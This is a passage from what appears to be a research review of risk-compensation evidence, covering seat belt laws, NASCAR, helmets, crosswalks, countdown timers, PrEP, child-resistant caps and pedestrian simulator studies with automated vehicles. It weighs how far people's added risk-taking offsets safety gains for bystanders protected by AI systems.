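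The prediction is the weak point, because if the equation predicted too few deaths for the late 1960s, regulation would look useless even if it had saved thousands of people. Peltzman had 19 yearly figures and six explanatory variables, several of which rose or fell together, so small changes in the equation could change the prediction a great deal. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, published together with a reply, reconstructed his equations and found them too unstable to use for prediction. It also objected that he had chosen some variables arbitrarily, left out important ones, and drawn conclusions about young drivers that did not match their accident record.

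Peltzman also compared states, but this comparison did not show the shift of deaths from occupants to pedestrians. Another problem is that his count of deaths outside cars included motorcyclists, whose deaths rise when more people take up motorcycling, whether or not car drivers have become reckless. When the model accounts for cars and motorcycles separately and drops the most doubtful proxy measures, it indicates that regulation reduced deaths. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated the basic model with richer data and likewise found little or no offset.

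Peltzman's idea that people take more risks when they are protected has held up much better than his estimate of the size of the effect. An offset ratio of 1, which means the added risk-taking cancels the whole benefit of the protection, is a poor starting assumption for anyone thinking about AI protection, and the later studies had better ways to test for it.

### Belt laws in the American states

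In December 1984, New York became the first American state to require people to wear seat belts, and the others followed at different times. Researchers could therefore estimate the laws' effects by comparing states that had a law with states that did not yet have one.

In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav used data on traffic deaths and belt use in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. To test for risk compensation, they looked at deaths among people who were not in cars. Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, so belt use can affect their deaths only by changing how people drive. If more of them die as belt use rises, belted drivers are probably putting them at greater risk by driving less carefully.

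Such a rise would not mean that pedestrians had become careless. A pedestrian seldom knows whether an approaching driver is wearing a belt and is no safer if the driver is, so the belt gives the pedestrian no reason to step out sooner.

Simply comparing belt use with deaths is misleading, because people are more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous. Cohen and Einav therefore compared each state only with itself over time, which removes lasting differences such as bad weather or poor roads. They then used only the part of the change in belt use that the laws explained, reasoning that the date of a law depended mostly on legislative timetables and politics. The table shows the percentage change in deaths per mile driven when belt use rises by a tenth, for example from 50 to 55 percent, with 95 percent margins of error.

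| Comparison in Cohen and Einav | Deaths in cars | Deaths outside cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between and within states | +1.1 (± 0.6) | +1.6 (± 1.1) |
| Within each state over time | −0.5 (± 0.4) | −1.2 (± 1.1) |
| Within each state, using only changes explained by belt laws | −1.3 (± 0.9) | −0.4 (± 2.4) |

The first row is weaker evidence for Peltzman than it looks, because in its middle column belt use appears to increase deaths among the people wearing belts, which suggests the estimates are biased. Cohen and Einav think the same bias explains why several earlier studies, including some by Garbacz, reported compensation. In the last row, belts reduce occupant deaths, and deaths outside cars show no clear change. A separate check on the number of accidents in 17 states also found no significant effect.

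Cohen and Einav correctly conclude that there is no significant evidence of compensation, but the margin of error in the bottom right cell is wide. About 5,000 people a year died outside cars, compared with 35,000 inside them, and in a small state the number of deaths outside cars fluctuates a lot from year to year. For a rise in national belt use from 68 to 90 percent, the government's target at the time, the estimate is compatible with anything from about 8 percent fewer deaths outside cars to about 6 percent more. If driving became 6 percent more dangerous for everybody, it would cancel roughly two fifths of the 14 percent reduction in deaths that the federal safety agency expected from the same rise in belt use. The study is therefore strong evidence against an offset ratio of 1 but does not rule out one of 0.4.

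One of Cohen and Einav's results does point towards compensation. When they related deaths to the laws without including belt use, states that let police stop drivers just for being unbelted had about 9 percent more deaths among people outside cars. The rise disappeared when they measured deaths in absolute rather than proportional terms. They doubted that compensation was the cause and left the result unexplained.

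Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced the study and added the years up to 2019, in which 21 more states moved to the stricter kind of law. The stricter laws cut occupant deaths by 5 to 9 percent. With the extra years, the puzzling 9 percent estimate for people outside cars became statistically insignificant. Most of the other estimates for this group were also close to zero, though some showed a rise in deaths, particularly those that gave populous states more weight. In three of the four versions with this weighting, deaths outside cars rose when a state tightened an existing law.

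In Anderson and colleagues' main analysis, occupant deaths were about 5 percent lower in the year a strict belt law began and nearly 9 percent lower after four or more years. If drivers eventually restored their old level of risk, as Wilde theorized, the benefit should have faded as they got used to feeling safer.

### Why belts save fewer lives than expected

Belt laws save fewer lives than a simple calculation suggests. Laboratory evidence cited by Cohen and Einav indicates that a belt prevents 40 to 50 percent of deaths among front-seat passengers in crashes. They estimate that a strict law raises belt use by about 22 percentage points, from an average of 31 percent before the law. If belts prevent 45 percent of deaths and nothing else changes, occupant deaths should fall by about 11 percent. Anderson and colleagues found a fall of 5 to 9 percent. If risk compensation explained the whole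 shortfall, the offset ratio would be about 0.2 to 0.6.

But much of that gap could exist even if nobody drove differently. Careful drivers are the first to buckle up, and people who ignore the law are more likely to crash. Belt use therefore rises less among people in serious crashes than among those observed at intersections, and the law saves fewer lives than expected. Cohen and Einav trace the gap between their estimate and the federal agency's to a similar mismatch. They expected the rise in belt use from 68 to 90 percent to save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the agency expected 5,536, using a figure based on belt use among drivers in fatal crashes. An offset ratio calculated from a shortfall is therefore better read as an upper limit.

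The choice of comparison group can also hide compensation. *Mandatory Seat Belt Laws in Eight States* (Wagenaar, Maybee and Sullivan, 1988) found that front-seat deaths fell by 8.7 percent in the first eight states with belt laws. One of its comparison groups was people outside cars. If belted drivers hit more pedestrians than they did before, this comparison overstates the benefit of belts.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by watching drivers instead of counting deaths. When Newfoundland made belts compulsory, belt use rose from 16 to 77 percent, while in Nova Scotia, which had no law, it hardly changed. Observers in both provinces recorded speed, following distance, stopping at amber lights and left turns in front of oncoming traffic. Behaviour changed similarly in both provinces, except that Newfoundlanders drove more slowly on expressways after the law, contrary to the theory's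 prediction. But in a 1994 experiment, people who normally went without belts drove faster and less carefully when belted. Perhaps people respond when they first put on a belt and then stop noticing it. The Newfoundland drivers may also have been thinking about the police.

### Britain's belt law

Britain came closer to a clean experiment, because seat belt use jumped when the law took effect on 31 January 1983. The share of drivers and front-seat passengers wearing belts had never exceeded 40 percent, and it rose immediately to about 95 percent, according to the minister's speech in Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament.

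The government asked Harvey and Durbin, two statisticians at the London School of Economics, to assess the law's effect independently. In *The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties* (1986), they used monthly casualty figures and a model that separates any sudden shift when the law began from the long-term trend and seasonal pattern. Blakemore, in *Trial Goes Full Circle*, quotes their results for people killed or seriously injured. The number fell by 23 percent among car drivers and by 0.5 percent among pedestrians. It rose by 5 percent among cyclists and by 3 percent among rear-seat passengers, whom the law did not cover. Only the change for drivers was statistically significant.

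The figures for deaths alone look worse. In the House of Commons debate on whether to keep the law, recorded in Hansard's *Seat Belts*, the MP Ivan Lawrence said that deaths had fallen by 18 percent among drivers and 25 percent among front-seat passengers but had risen by 27 percent among rear-seat passengers, at least 14 percent among pedestrians and more than 40 percent among cyclists. Lawrence opposed the law and did not explain how he had calculated the figures for pedestrians and cyclists, so they deserve some suspicion. But Harvey and Durbin said they could not fully explain why deaths and serious injuries had changed so differently in these groups.

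Serious injuries are far more numerous than deaths, so chance affects them less, but the category included everything from a broken finger to paralysis, and medical evidence cited by Lawrence indicated that 70 percent of cyclists' injuries went unreported. Deaths are rarer but nearly always recorded. The two measures could also differ because belted drivers drove faster, since a faster car is more likely to kill the pedestrian it hits. But in that case serious injuries to pedestrians would probably have risen somewhat too, and they did not.

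The most suggestive evidence is the type of vehicle involved. *1986 Speech on Seatbelts* (Waller, 1986) reports that the increases among pedestrians and cyclists involved cars and light vans, most of whose drivers now wore belts, and not heavy goods vehicles. The minister acknowledged that casualties from collisions with cars and light vans had risen while others had fallen. Risk compensation predicts this pattern, which bad weather or a fashion for cycling would not easily produce. Officials said that the rise among pedestrians followed a long-term trend and that more passengers had moved to the back seat. The move to the back seat could explain the deaths there but not the pedestrian deaths.

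Estimates of the law's total benefit depend on how much of the increase in deaths among other road users one attributes to belts. *Road Casualties in Great Britain During the First Year with Seat-Belt Legislation* credited the law with preventing around 500 deaths among drivers and front-seat passengers in its first year, and found no convincing evidence that it harmed others. The government claimed a net saving of at least 200 lives a year on the most pessimistic assumptions, which allowed for such increases. The two figures come from different calculations, but a critic who attributed the whole difference to reckless driving would conclude that it offset about 60 percent of the lives saved in the front seats.

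The geographer John Adams argued that the seat belt law had saved no lives overall and had only moved risk from car occupants to pedestrians and cyclists. Part of his evidence in *Seat belts* is that the number of pedestrians and cyclists killed for every car occupant killed rose from 0.81 to 1.00 in 1983. But that ratio also rises when belts save car occupants. If deaths in cars fall by 19 percent and deaths outside them do not change, it goes from 0.81 to 1.00. Official counts in Hansard (1985) show 18 percent fewer driver deaths and 20 percent fewer front-passenger deaths in the law's first 20 months, so the ratio could have risen this much even if no risk had moved to pedestrians and cyclists.

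Adams raised a stronger objection, that Britain had introduced a new breath-testing machine and campaigned against drunk driving in the same year. Lawrence, drawing on Adams's work, said that deaths had fallen by 23 percent between 10 pm and 4 am but that driver deaths at other times had fallen by only 3 percent. Belts should work equally well at any hour, so the measures against drunk driving probably account for some of the apparent benefit. However, less drunk driving would also have saved pedestrians, which could have concealed an increase in the number killed by belted drivers.

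Lawrence also quoted a leaked government study of eight European countries with belt laws. It estimated that injuries would rise by 11 percent among pedestrians and by 12 to 13 percent among other people outside cars, while deaths among car users would hardly change. As Lawrence quoted it, the study used a simple statistical model and included doubts about the reliability of some of its estimates. The American studies cover dozens of laws passed at different times, so they can better separate the effect of belts from other changes in the same year, and they found a much smaller effect. British drivers may well have passed some risk on to pedestrians and cyclists, but the evidence that this fully offset the benefit of belts is poor.

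### Stock-car racing

Researchers studying accidents on public roads rarely know who was driving, in what weather, or how carefully. They know many of these details for races in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. In Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), the economist Russell Sobel said that racing let him observe "the same drivers, on the same tracks and in the same weather conditions" as their cars became safer. NASCAR also makes safety equipment compulsory, so careless drivers use it as well as cautious ones.

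Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found strong support for compensation. They analysed NASCAR races from 1972 to 1993 and estimated that a 10 percent improvement in car safety led to about 2 percent more reckless driving, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). If crashes rise in proportion to recklessness, injuries fall by about 8 percent instead of 10, an offset ratio of roughly 0.2. To check that changes in who was racing had not produced the result, they also followed five drivers with long careers and found that these drivers had more accidents as cars became safer. Andrew Maness later analysed 662 races from 1994 to 2013 and estimated that the same improvement in safety increased reckless driving by up to 3.8 percent, which would make the offset ratio about a third.

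Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied what happened when NASCAR required drivers to wear a restraint that holds the head and neck in a crash. Serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, but the number of accidents per race went up, and so did the risk to spectators and pit crews. The additional accidents offset very little of the drivers' benefit. Pit crews got no benefit from the restraint, because it protected only the driver, so the additional crashes only added to their risk. If everyone's injuries were counted together, the rule would look like a great success and the added risk to pit crews would be hidden.

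Racing drivers are unusual in ways that could raise or lower the estimates. They win money by taking risks, so they have more reason than commuters to respond to extra safety by driving faster. They also already drive close to the car's limits, which leaves them less room to become more aggressive. They still give up only a fifth to a third of the added safety, which is a good reason to doubt that ordinary people usually give up all of it.

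### Cyclists and helmets

Researchers have more control when studying helmets than when studying seat belt laws, because they can decide who wears a helmet. Gamble and Walker told 80 adults that they were taking part in an eye-tracking study. The eye tracker was mounted on a bicycle helmet for some and on a baseball cap for the rest. Participants then inflated balloons on a computer screen. Each pump earned them more, but they lost a balloon's earnings if it burst, so pumping for longer meant taking more risk. The helmet group took more risk and also scored higher on a questionnaire about thrill-seeking.

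A helmet cannot protect anyone from a balloon bursting on a screen, so Gamble and Walker suggest that wearing one makes people think of safety without noticing, and that this makes them bolder in general. If so, a customer who has just read about a bank's fraud protection might become less careful about something unrelated. But one experiment with 80 people is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and the helmet group may by chance have included bolder people.

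An attempt to reproduce the finding only partly succeeded. Schmidt and colleagues, in *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control* (2019), recorded brain activity while people with and without helmets played a different gambling game. People in helmets did not take more risks overall. They chose the riskier option about half the time, however risky the alternative was, and showed a weaker brain signal that researchers associate with self-control. The helmet may have a real effect here, but it differs from the one Gamble and Walker reported.

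In a Norwegian experiment by Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg (2011), 35 cyclists rode 0.4 kilometres downhill, once with a helmet and once without. Those who normally wore a helmet rode more slowly and felt less safe without it. The other cyclists rode at the same speed either way. The regular wearers' slower riding is consistent with compensation, since they may have come to ride faster because of the helmet, but they may also have slowed down because they were uncomfortable without familiar equipment. The result for non-wearers matters more for a helmet law, which would mainly affect people who do not already wear one. It gives no sign that they would speed up, at least on the first ride.

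Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (2019). Eighteen found no support for the idea that helmets make cyclists take more risks, three had mixed results, and two, both from the same laboratory, supported it. In many of the other studies, helmet wearers rode more safely.

This count is weaker evidence against compensation than it looks. Cautious people are more likely to choose a helmet, so wearers could ride more safely than other cyclists and still take more risks than they would bareheaded. In the belt studies, dangerous roads encouraged people to buckle up and made compensation look larger than it was; with helmets, cautious personalities can make it look smaller. A count also gives a small study the same vote as a large one and does not estimate the size of any effect. What it does make unlikely is a large and general increase in risk-taking,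 which 18 of 23 studies would hardly have missed. (All of this concerns the cyclist's own behaviour. Whether drivers pass closer to a cyclist in a helmet is a separate dispute.)

### From wearers to bystanders

Excluding Peltzman's estimate, the more credible studies of seat belts, neck restraints and helmets suggest an offset ratio between zero and one half. That range is a reasonable first guess for bystanders protected by AI, but their situation differs in several ways that could raise or lower the ratio.

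People seem to compensate more for devices that prevent crashes than for devices, such as belts and helmets, that reduce the harm from them. In Munich, part of a taxi fleet had antilock brakes and the rest had ordinary ones, in otherwise identical cars. Over three years, the taxis with antilock brakes crashed at least as often as the others, which is close to a full offset of the brakes' safety benefit. A belted driver who takes a bend too fast still expects a crash to hurt and wants to avoid one, whereas a pedestrian who is sure that a robotaxi will stop does not expect to be hit.

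Drivers also know whether their belts are fastened, whereas bystanders often have to guess whether they are protected. A pedestrian can mistake an ordinary car for a robotaxi, and a customer can wrongly assume that the bank screens a certain kind of payment. The person then gives up a precaution without gaining any protection. Belt studies cannot be used to estimate how often this happens, because hardly anyone believes they are wearing a belt when they are not.

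However, many bystanders may never think about the protection. A racing driver in a new restraint meets Hedlund's conditions for compensation more fully than most bank customers do. The belt evidence suggests that even people who meet these conditions may change little. Drivers in Newfoundland did not speed up, although they could feel their belts every day and were free to drive faster.

The benefits of belt laws lasted, but seat belts worked in much the same way in 1995 as in 1985, so a driver's idea of how much they help does not go out of date. A bank customer can be left with an outdated idea of how well the bank's software protects them when fraudsters learn to get past it.

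The test on people outside cars also doesn't carry over to robotaxis, because a robotaxi's braking, unlike a seat belt, protects pedestrians. If robotaxis hit more pedestrians, researchers couldn't tell from a count of deaths whether the software was driving worse or pedestrians were stepping out sooner.

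## Studies in which one person's protection changes another person's caution

Researchers have studied how people respond to protection that somebody else wears or installs, such as how drivers overtake cyclists who wear helmets and how pedestrians behave at painted crossings. None of these studies involved AI, but they are closer to the case of a pedestrian near a robotaxi than studies of how drivers respond to their own seat belts.

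### Drivers passing a cyclist in a helmet

In May and June 2006 the psychologist Ian Walker cycled 320 kilometres around Salisbury and Bristol with a hidden distance sensor on his bicycle. Every few kilometres he put on or took off a helmet, or changed how far he rode from the edge of the road. *Drivers overtaking bicyclists* (Walker, 2007) reports that, across 2,355 overtakes, drivers came closer when he wore the helmet. When he compared the closest quarter of overtakes with the widest quarter, the helmet raised the odds of a close one by about 40 percent.

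Drivers might pass closer because they think a helmeted cyclist would be less badly hurt. This would be risk compensation based on someone else's protection, but Walker doubted that most drivers would find any collision with a cyclist acceptable. His alternative explanation was that drivers take a helmet as a sign of an experienced rider who won't wobble. An earlier British study of drivers' attitudes had found that many see helmeted cyclists as more sensible and predictable. Under this explanation, drivers pass closer because a collision seems less likely, not because the helmet protects the cyclist.

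Walker also rode up and down one road with and without a long wig. Drivers left over 14 centimetres more room when he wore the wig and looked like a woman from behind. A wig gives no protection, so drivers respond to a cyclist's appearance for reasons other than safety equipment. This makes the second explanation for the helmet result more plausible but does not rule out the first.

Olivier and Walter (2013), in *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*, reanalysed the same overtakes. The average gap was about 1.61 metres without the helmet and 1.52 metres with it. The difference arose partly because Walker had ridden very close to the kerb more often without the helmet, and drivers leave more room for cyclists who ride there. When Olivier and Walter adjusted for his position, the size of the vehicle and the city, the difference fell to 5.8 centimetres, which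 was still statistically significant.

Olivier and Walter then counted only overtakes closer than one metre, the minimum distance that safety campaigns often recommend. These made up 5.2 percent of overtakes with the helmet and 4.1 percent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. They concluded that wearing a helmet does not lead to unsafe driving.

Robinson and Walker (2019), in *Bicycle helmet wearing is associated with closer overtaking by drivers*, replied that this test had too little statistical power and that a slightly different definition of "close" would reverse the conclusion. They are right about the power, since only 109 overtakes were closer than a metre and the adjusted result is compatible with anything from 24 percent lower to 68 percent higher odds of such an overtake when the rider wears a helmet. If "close" means within 1.5 metres, Olivier and Walter's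 method gives significantly higher odds of a close overtake with a helmet.

Olivier and Walter also argued, mistakenly, that Walker's sample was so large that it risked producing a spurious result. A large sample makes small differences easier to detect, but it doesn't make false ones more common. Their better point is that a difference of 6 centimetres may not matter when most drivers leave a metre and a half.

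The shift was probably real on Walker's rides, but it may not hold more generally. He was the only cyclist, and he knew when he was wearing the helmet, so he could have ridden slightly differently without noticing. *Influences on lateral passing distance when motor vehicles overtake bicycles*, a review of 36 independent studies, found mixed results for cyclists' characteristics such as gender and type of rider.

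Walker measured only behaviour. A bus and a lorry each hit him during the study, both while he was wearing the helmet, but two collisions are too few to support a conclusion. Nobody knows how many collisions would result from drivers passing 6 centimetres closer, so the data cannot give an offset ratio.

### Pedestrians at painted crossings

In the Herms count, painted crosswalks had about twice the collision rate of unpainted ones, but the count did not establish whether the paint had made pedestrians careless. Zegeer and colleagues did a much larger study for the US Federal Highway Administration, *Safety Effects of Marked Versus Unmarked Crosswalks at Uncontrolled Locations* (2005). They compared 1,000 marked crossings with 1,000 unmarked ones over about five years, adjusting for the numbers of pedestrians and vehicles.

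Marked and unmarked crossings were equally safe on two-lane roads, and on wider roads with up to 12,000 vehicles a day. On wider roads, marked crossings had more crashes per pedestrian once traffic exceeded 12,000 vehicles a day, or 15,000 if the road had a raised island in the middle. If the markings make people careless, they either do so mainly on wide, busy roads or do little harm elsewhere.

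The types of crash give a rough idea of what went wrong. About 66 percent of the pedestrians in the study used the marked crossings, so if marked and unmarked crossings were equally dangerous, there would have been about twice as many crashes at the marked ones. The last column of this table adjusts only for that difference.

| What happened | Crashes at marked crossings | Crashes at unmarked crossings | Rate per pedestrian, marked ÷ unmarked |
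| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian stepped or ran into the vehicle's path | 41 | 23 | 0.9 |
| Driver going straight on failed to yield | 78 | 13 | 3.1 |
| Driver was turning or merging | 36 | 5 | 3.7 |
| One driver stopped, and another in the next lane hit the pedestrian | 33 | 0 | – |
| All crashes | 188 | 41 | 2.4 |

Pedestrians were no more likely to dash in front of a vehicle at a marked crossing than at an unmarked one, and in most of the additional crashes a driver should have given way. This is evidence against the simplest version of the false-security theory, in which markings make people run into the road. But pedestrians who trust the markings may still walk calmly in front of drivers who don't stop, since the police would blame the driver for those crashes.

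Crashes in which a second driver passes a stopped car may also be more common at marked crossings because drivers stop more often there, not because pedestrians are careless. But even without these crashes, the crude crash rate would be nearly twice as high at marked crossings as at unmarked ones.

The main rival explanation is that different people use marked and unmarked crossings. More than 70 percent of the children under 12 and adults over 64 in the study used the marked ones, and older pedestrians had more crashes than expected for their numbers. The paint may draw them away from a nearby traffic signal. This explanation partly overlaps with reduced caution, though. Walking to the signal is a precaution, and someone who skips it because they trust the paint is taking less care, even if they look both ways before crossing.

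In the Federal Highway Administration's *Pedestrian Crosswalk Case Studies*, Knoblauch and colleagues observed people's behaviour at 11 intersections in four American cities before and after workers painted crosswalks or, at one site, made an existing crosswalk more visible. Aggressive crossing, defined as forcing a driver to slow down or stop, stayed at about 0.4 cases an hour. At least 95 percent of pedestrians looked for traffic at some point, both before and after the change.

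The study's conclusion that there was "absolutely no evidence" of reduced vigilance is a little too strong. When no vehicle was coming, the share of people in the crosswalk who looked while still at the kerb fell from 67 to 55 percent, and the share who looked while crossing rose from 75 to 85 percent. Both changes were statistically significant. People who step off before looking are taking slightly less care, but there was no significant change when a vehicle was approaching.

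A more serious limitation is that Knoblauch and colleagues studied fairly narrow, low-speed streets, where Zegeer and colleagues would expect crosswalk markings to make little difference to crashes. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. Neither recorded how carefully pedestrians behaved on the wide, busy roads where marked crossings had more crashes. Observers also can't see whether a pedestrian expects the driver to stop, which is what the false-security theory is about.

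### Drivers who read the pedestrians' countdown

Between November 2006 and December 2008, Toronto added timers to its pedestrian signals. The timers show pedestrians how long they have left to cross, but drivers can read them too. In *Paging Inspector Sands*, Kapoor and Magesan (2012) used police records from 2004 to 2008 to study how the timers affected collisions at 1,794 intersections.

The city installed the timers while fitting energy-saving lamps and ordered the work mainly by cost, so dangerous intersections did not get timers first. This avoids a common problem in studies of safety measures. Kapoor and Magesan compared each intersection with itself over time, and used the intersections still waiting for a timer to account for citywide trends.

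Collisions rose by about 5 percent, or roughly 21 a month across the city. The increase came from collisions between vehicles, and many of the additional ones involved a driver following too closely. Collisions between vehicles and pedestrians fell, although the decrease was only marginally significant. By these estimates, the city had nearly four more collisions between vehicles for each pedestrian collision it avoided. Whether total harm rose depends on how much worse it is to hit a pedestrian than another car. A low-speed rear-end collision often injures nobody, so the timers could have increased collisions and still reduced serious harm.

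Kapoor and Magesan explain the result with a model in which two drivers approach an intersection and each can be cautious or aggressive. A driver who learns that more time remains than expected becomes more aggressive, and one who learns that less remains becomes more cautious. In the model the first effect is larger, so drivers are more aggressive on average. Kapoor and Magesan also considered whether the timers merely distracted drivers, but distraction should fade as people get used to the timers, and the estimated increase in collisions was larger in the long run than just after installation.

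Drivers use the timer to judge whether they can still catch the light. It doesn't make them feel better protected, so this isn't quite risk compensation. The study is still a useful warning that a signal meant for one group can change the behaviour of another, which also applies to an external display on a robotaxi that nearby drivers can read. Conversable Economist (2014) reports one suggested remedy, a spoken countdown that only pedestrians can hear. It also reports Kapoor and Magesan's later conclusion that timers can improve safety in dangerous cities but may reduce it in safe ones.

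Studies disagree about the effect on pedestrians. Camden, Buliung and colleagues (2012), in *The impact of pedestrian countdown signals on pedestrian-motor vehicle collisions*, analysed 9,262 collisions at 1,965 Toronto intersections and found practically no change. Richmond, Willan and colleagues (2014), a team with several of the same members, analysed the same number of collisions at the same number of intersections and found a 26 percent increase. Kapoor and Magesan found a decrease in the same city, so the result must depend heavily on the statistical model. Their estimate for all collisions changed sign when they allowed for the citywide trend. If pedestrian collisions did rise, pedestrians may have started to hurry across in the last few seconds, but collision counts alone cannot separate this from more aggressive driving.

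### Condom use when other men take preventive drugs

Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is medication that HIV-negative people take to avoid infection. It also gives some protection to people who don't take it, because a partner on PrEP is very unlikely to have caught HIV. A man who knows that many others are taking PrEP might stop using condoms even though he doesn't take it himself.

Holt and colleagues looked for such a change in a 2018 study of gay and bisexual men in Melbourne and Sydney. They analysed questionnaires from nearly 17,000 men with casual partners, collected from 2013 to 2017 as PrEP use grew quickly. The share who were taking PrEP and had sex without condoms rose from about 1 to 16 percent. The share who always used condoms with casual partners fell from 46 to 31 percent.

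Both changes are about 15 percentage points, but the fall in consistent condom use may include men who were not taking PrEP. Australian programmes offered PrEP first to men at high risk of HIV, many of whom were already having sex without condoms. To the extent that those men make up the 15 points, other men must have given up consistent condom use without taking PrEP for the overall share to fall so far. The rest of the fall would be ordinary compensation by men who stopped using condoms when they started PrEP. Each survey used a new sample, so the data cannot show how many men gave up consistent condom use without taking the drug.

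Even a clear fall in condom use among men not on PrEP could have other causes. Condom use was already declining before PrEP arrived. Men were also learning that effective treatment stops people with HIV from passing it on, which gave them a separate reason to feel safe. And if the most or least cautious men started PrEP, average behaviour among the rest would change even if no individual did anything differently.

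The questionnaires measured behaviour, not infections. In a separate 2018 study, Grulich and colleagues found that new HIV diagnoses among gay and bisexual men in New South Wales fell by about a quarter in the year after a large PrEP programme began. Any loss of caution among other men was therefore too small to cancel the benefit for HIV, at least in the first year. Condoms also protect against other sexually transmitted infections, which PrEP does not prevent.

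### Parents, medicine caps and swimming lessons

In the early 1970s the US government began to require child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other medicines. The economist Kip Viscusi argued in *The Lulling Effect* (1984) that the caps had made parents less careful. He found no clear drop in aspirin poisonings beyond the existing downward trend. Poisonings from other painkillers rose, including painkillers that did not yet need the new caps, and he estimated about 3,500 additional child poisonings a year. Parents may have left bottles open because the caps were a nuisance, or stopped putting medicines out of reach because they thought the caps would keep children safe.

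The second possibility is spillover, in which safety caps make parents less careful with all their medicines, including those without caps. But paracetamol was replacing aspirin in many American homes during those years. With more paracetamol within children's reach, poisonings could have increased even if parents were just as careful as before. Viscusi inferred carelessness from poisoning records and did not observe how families stored their medicines.

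Later work on deaths indicates that the caps did help. Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the US consumer product safety regulator, estimated in 1996 that safety caps on prescription medicines had cut child deaths from those medicines by about 45 percent, saving some 460 lives between 1974 and 1992. He later estimated that caps reduced child deaths from aspirin by about a third. These figures also depend on a prediction of what would have happened without the caps, and they cover only deaths, while most poisonings are not fatal. They do include any deaths caused by parents being less careful with the capped medicines, and still show a large net benefit. They exclude poisonings from medicines without safety caps, so they cannot settle Viscusi's claim about spillover.

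In a 2002 study, the psychologist Barbara Morrongiello and her coauthor Major described everyday activities such as cycling to parents and asked how much risk they would let their child take with and without safety gear. Parents generally allowed more risk with the gear on. This is close to the case of a parent relying on an online filter, because the child wears the gear and the parent decides how cautious to be. But the parents were answering questions about imagined situations, and the study did not record injuries. Some extra freedom is also reasonable if a helmet or knee pads make a fall less serious.

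In a later study, published in 2013, Morrongiello and colleagues followed parents whose children, aged two to five, were taking swimming lessons. As the lessons went on, parents became more confident that their child could stay safe in the water and thought their child needed less supervision. The children were also getting older and swimming better, so part of this change may have been justified. But it is dangerous if parents overestimate how much a few months of lessons can protect a toddler. The study measured parents' judgments, not how closely they watched their children.

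Evidence on drownings is more reassuring. Brenner and colleagues compared children who had drowned with similar children who had not, and reported in 2009 that swimming lessons were associated with an 88 percent lower risk of drowning at ages one to four. The margin of error was very wide, and parents who pay for lessons may be more careful in other ways. But if lessons made parents so careless that the harm outweighed the benefit, lessons should have been associated with a higher risk of drowning.

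### How the studies compare

| Study | Who might relax | What the researchers found | Was harm measured? | Main rival explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker, helmets | Drivers | Overtaking about 6 cm closer after adjustment | No | Drivers think helmeted cyclists are more predictable |
| Zegeer and colleagues, crosswalks | Pedestrians | More crashes at marked crossings on wide, busy roads | Yes, pedestrian crashes | More children and older people use marked crossings |
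| Knoblauch and colleagues, crosswalks | Pedestrians | Little change in looking or aggressive crossing | No | Narrow, slow streets may hide an effect that exists elsewhere |
| Kapoor and Magesan, countdowns | Drivers | About 5 percent more collisions, with more tailgating | Yes, all recorded collisions | Drivers respond to information, not protection |
| Holt and colleagues, PrEP | Men not taking the drug | Less consistent condom use overall | No | Men on PrEP account for the change |
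| Viscusi, medicine caps | Parents | More poisonings from other painkillers | Yes, poisonings | More paracetamol in homes |
| Morrongiello and Major, safety gear | Parents | More risk allowed in imagined situations | No | Extra freedom may be justified |
| Morrongiello and colleagues, swimming | Parents | Less supervision thought necessary | No | Children really were swimming better |

The studies with the most convincing evidence of a change in care, such as Walker's and Morrongiello's, did not measure harm. The crosswalk and medicine-cap studies did, but their only evidence of carelessness was the harm itself. Kapoor and Magesan came closest to measuring both, since the police recorded tailgating as well as collisions. Their causal claim is also the strongest of the group because of the timing of the installations. But the drivers in Toronto were trying to catch a green light, and nothing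 suggests that they felt protected.

The studies also differ in who bears the harm. Pedestrians who are careless at a painted crossing endanger themselves, while drivers who pass too close endanger the cyclist and parents who leave a medicine bottle open endanger the child. People might be more willing to relax when someone else would be hurt, or parents might guard a child more carefully than they guard themselves. The studies differ in too many other ways to show whether either is true.

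## Simulator experiments with pedestrians and automated vehicles

In a simulator, researchers can tell a pedestrian that a car will stop and then let it drive on, which would be too dangerous on a street. They can see directly whether people who expect protection stop checking for themselves. Researchers who studied crosswalks and medicine caps had to infer this from accidents.

### How a crossing experiment works

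The participant stands on a virtual kerb, watches a vehicle approach and decides whether to cross. The most realistic laboratories use a CAVE, a room whose walls serve as screens. The participant wears tracked glasses, walks freely and can see their own body. A headset is cheaper, but it hides the participant's body and often leaves room for only a few steps. In the cheapest version, people watch a video and press a button when they would step out, much as Evans and Herman's drivers indicated the last moment they would pull out.

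Each vehicle approach is one trial, and a participant may complete from a dozen to ninety trials. The computer records when the person steps off the kerb and where they are when the vehicle passes. From this, researchers can calculate the accepted gap, the time or distance to the next vehicle when the pedestrian chooses to cross. They can also calculate the post-encroachment time, the time between the pedestrian leaving a spot and the vehicle reaching it. Someone who steps out 5 seconds before a car arrives and clears its path in 3 seconds leaves a post-encroachment time of 2 seconds. In many experiments, researchers also ask participants after each trial how risky the crossing felt and how much they trusted the vehicle.

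An AV has no driver who can make eye contact or wave a pedestrian across. Several carmakers have therefore proposed external displays, also called eHMIs, which use lights, symbols or text to show people outside what the AV is about to do. Researchers often judge these displays by how soon people cross. In *Pedestrian interaction with multiple highly automated vehicles* (2026), Wilbrink and Oehl had 40 people each make 16 crossing decisions in an area without formal traffic rules, with AVs approaching from both sides. Some of the AVs had a band of light that pulsed when they were going to yield. In other trials, simulated smart glasses showed participants the AV's path and exact stopping point. Both kinds of signal led people to cross sooner and feel safer.

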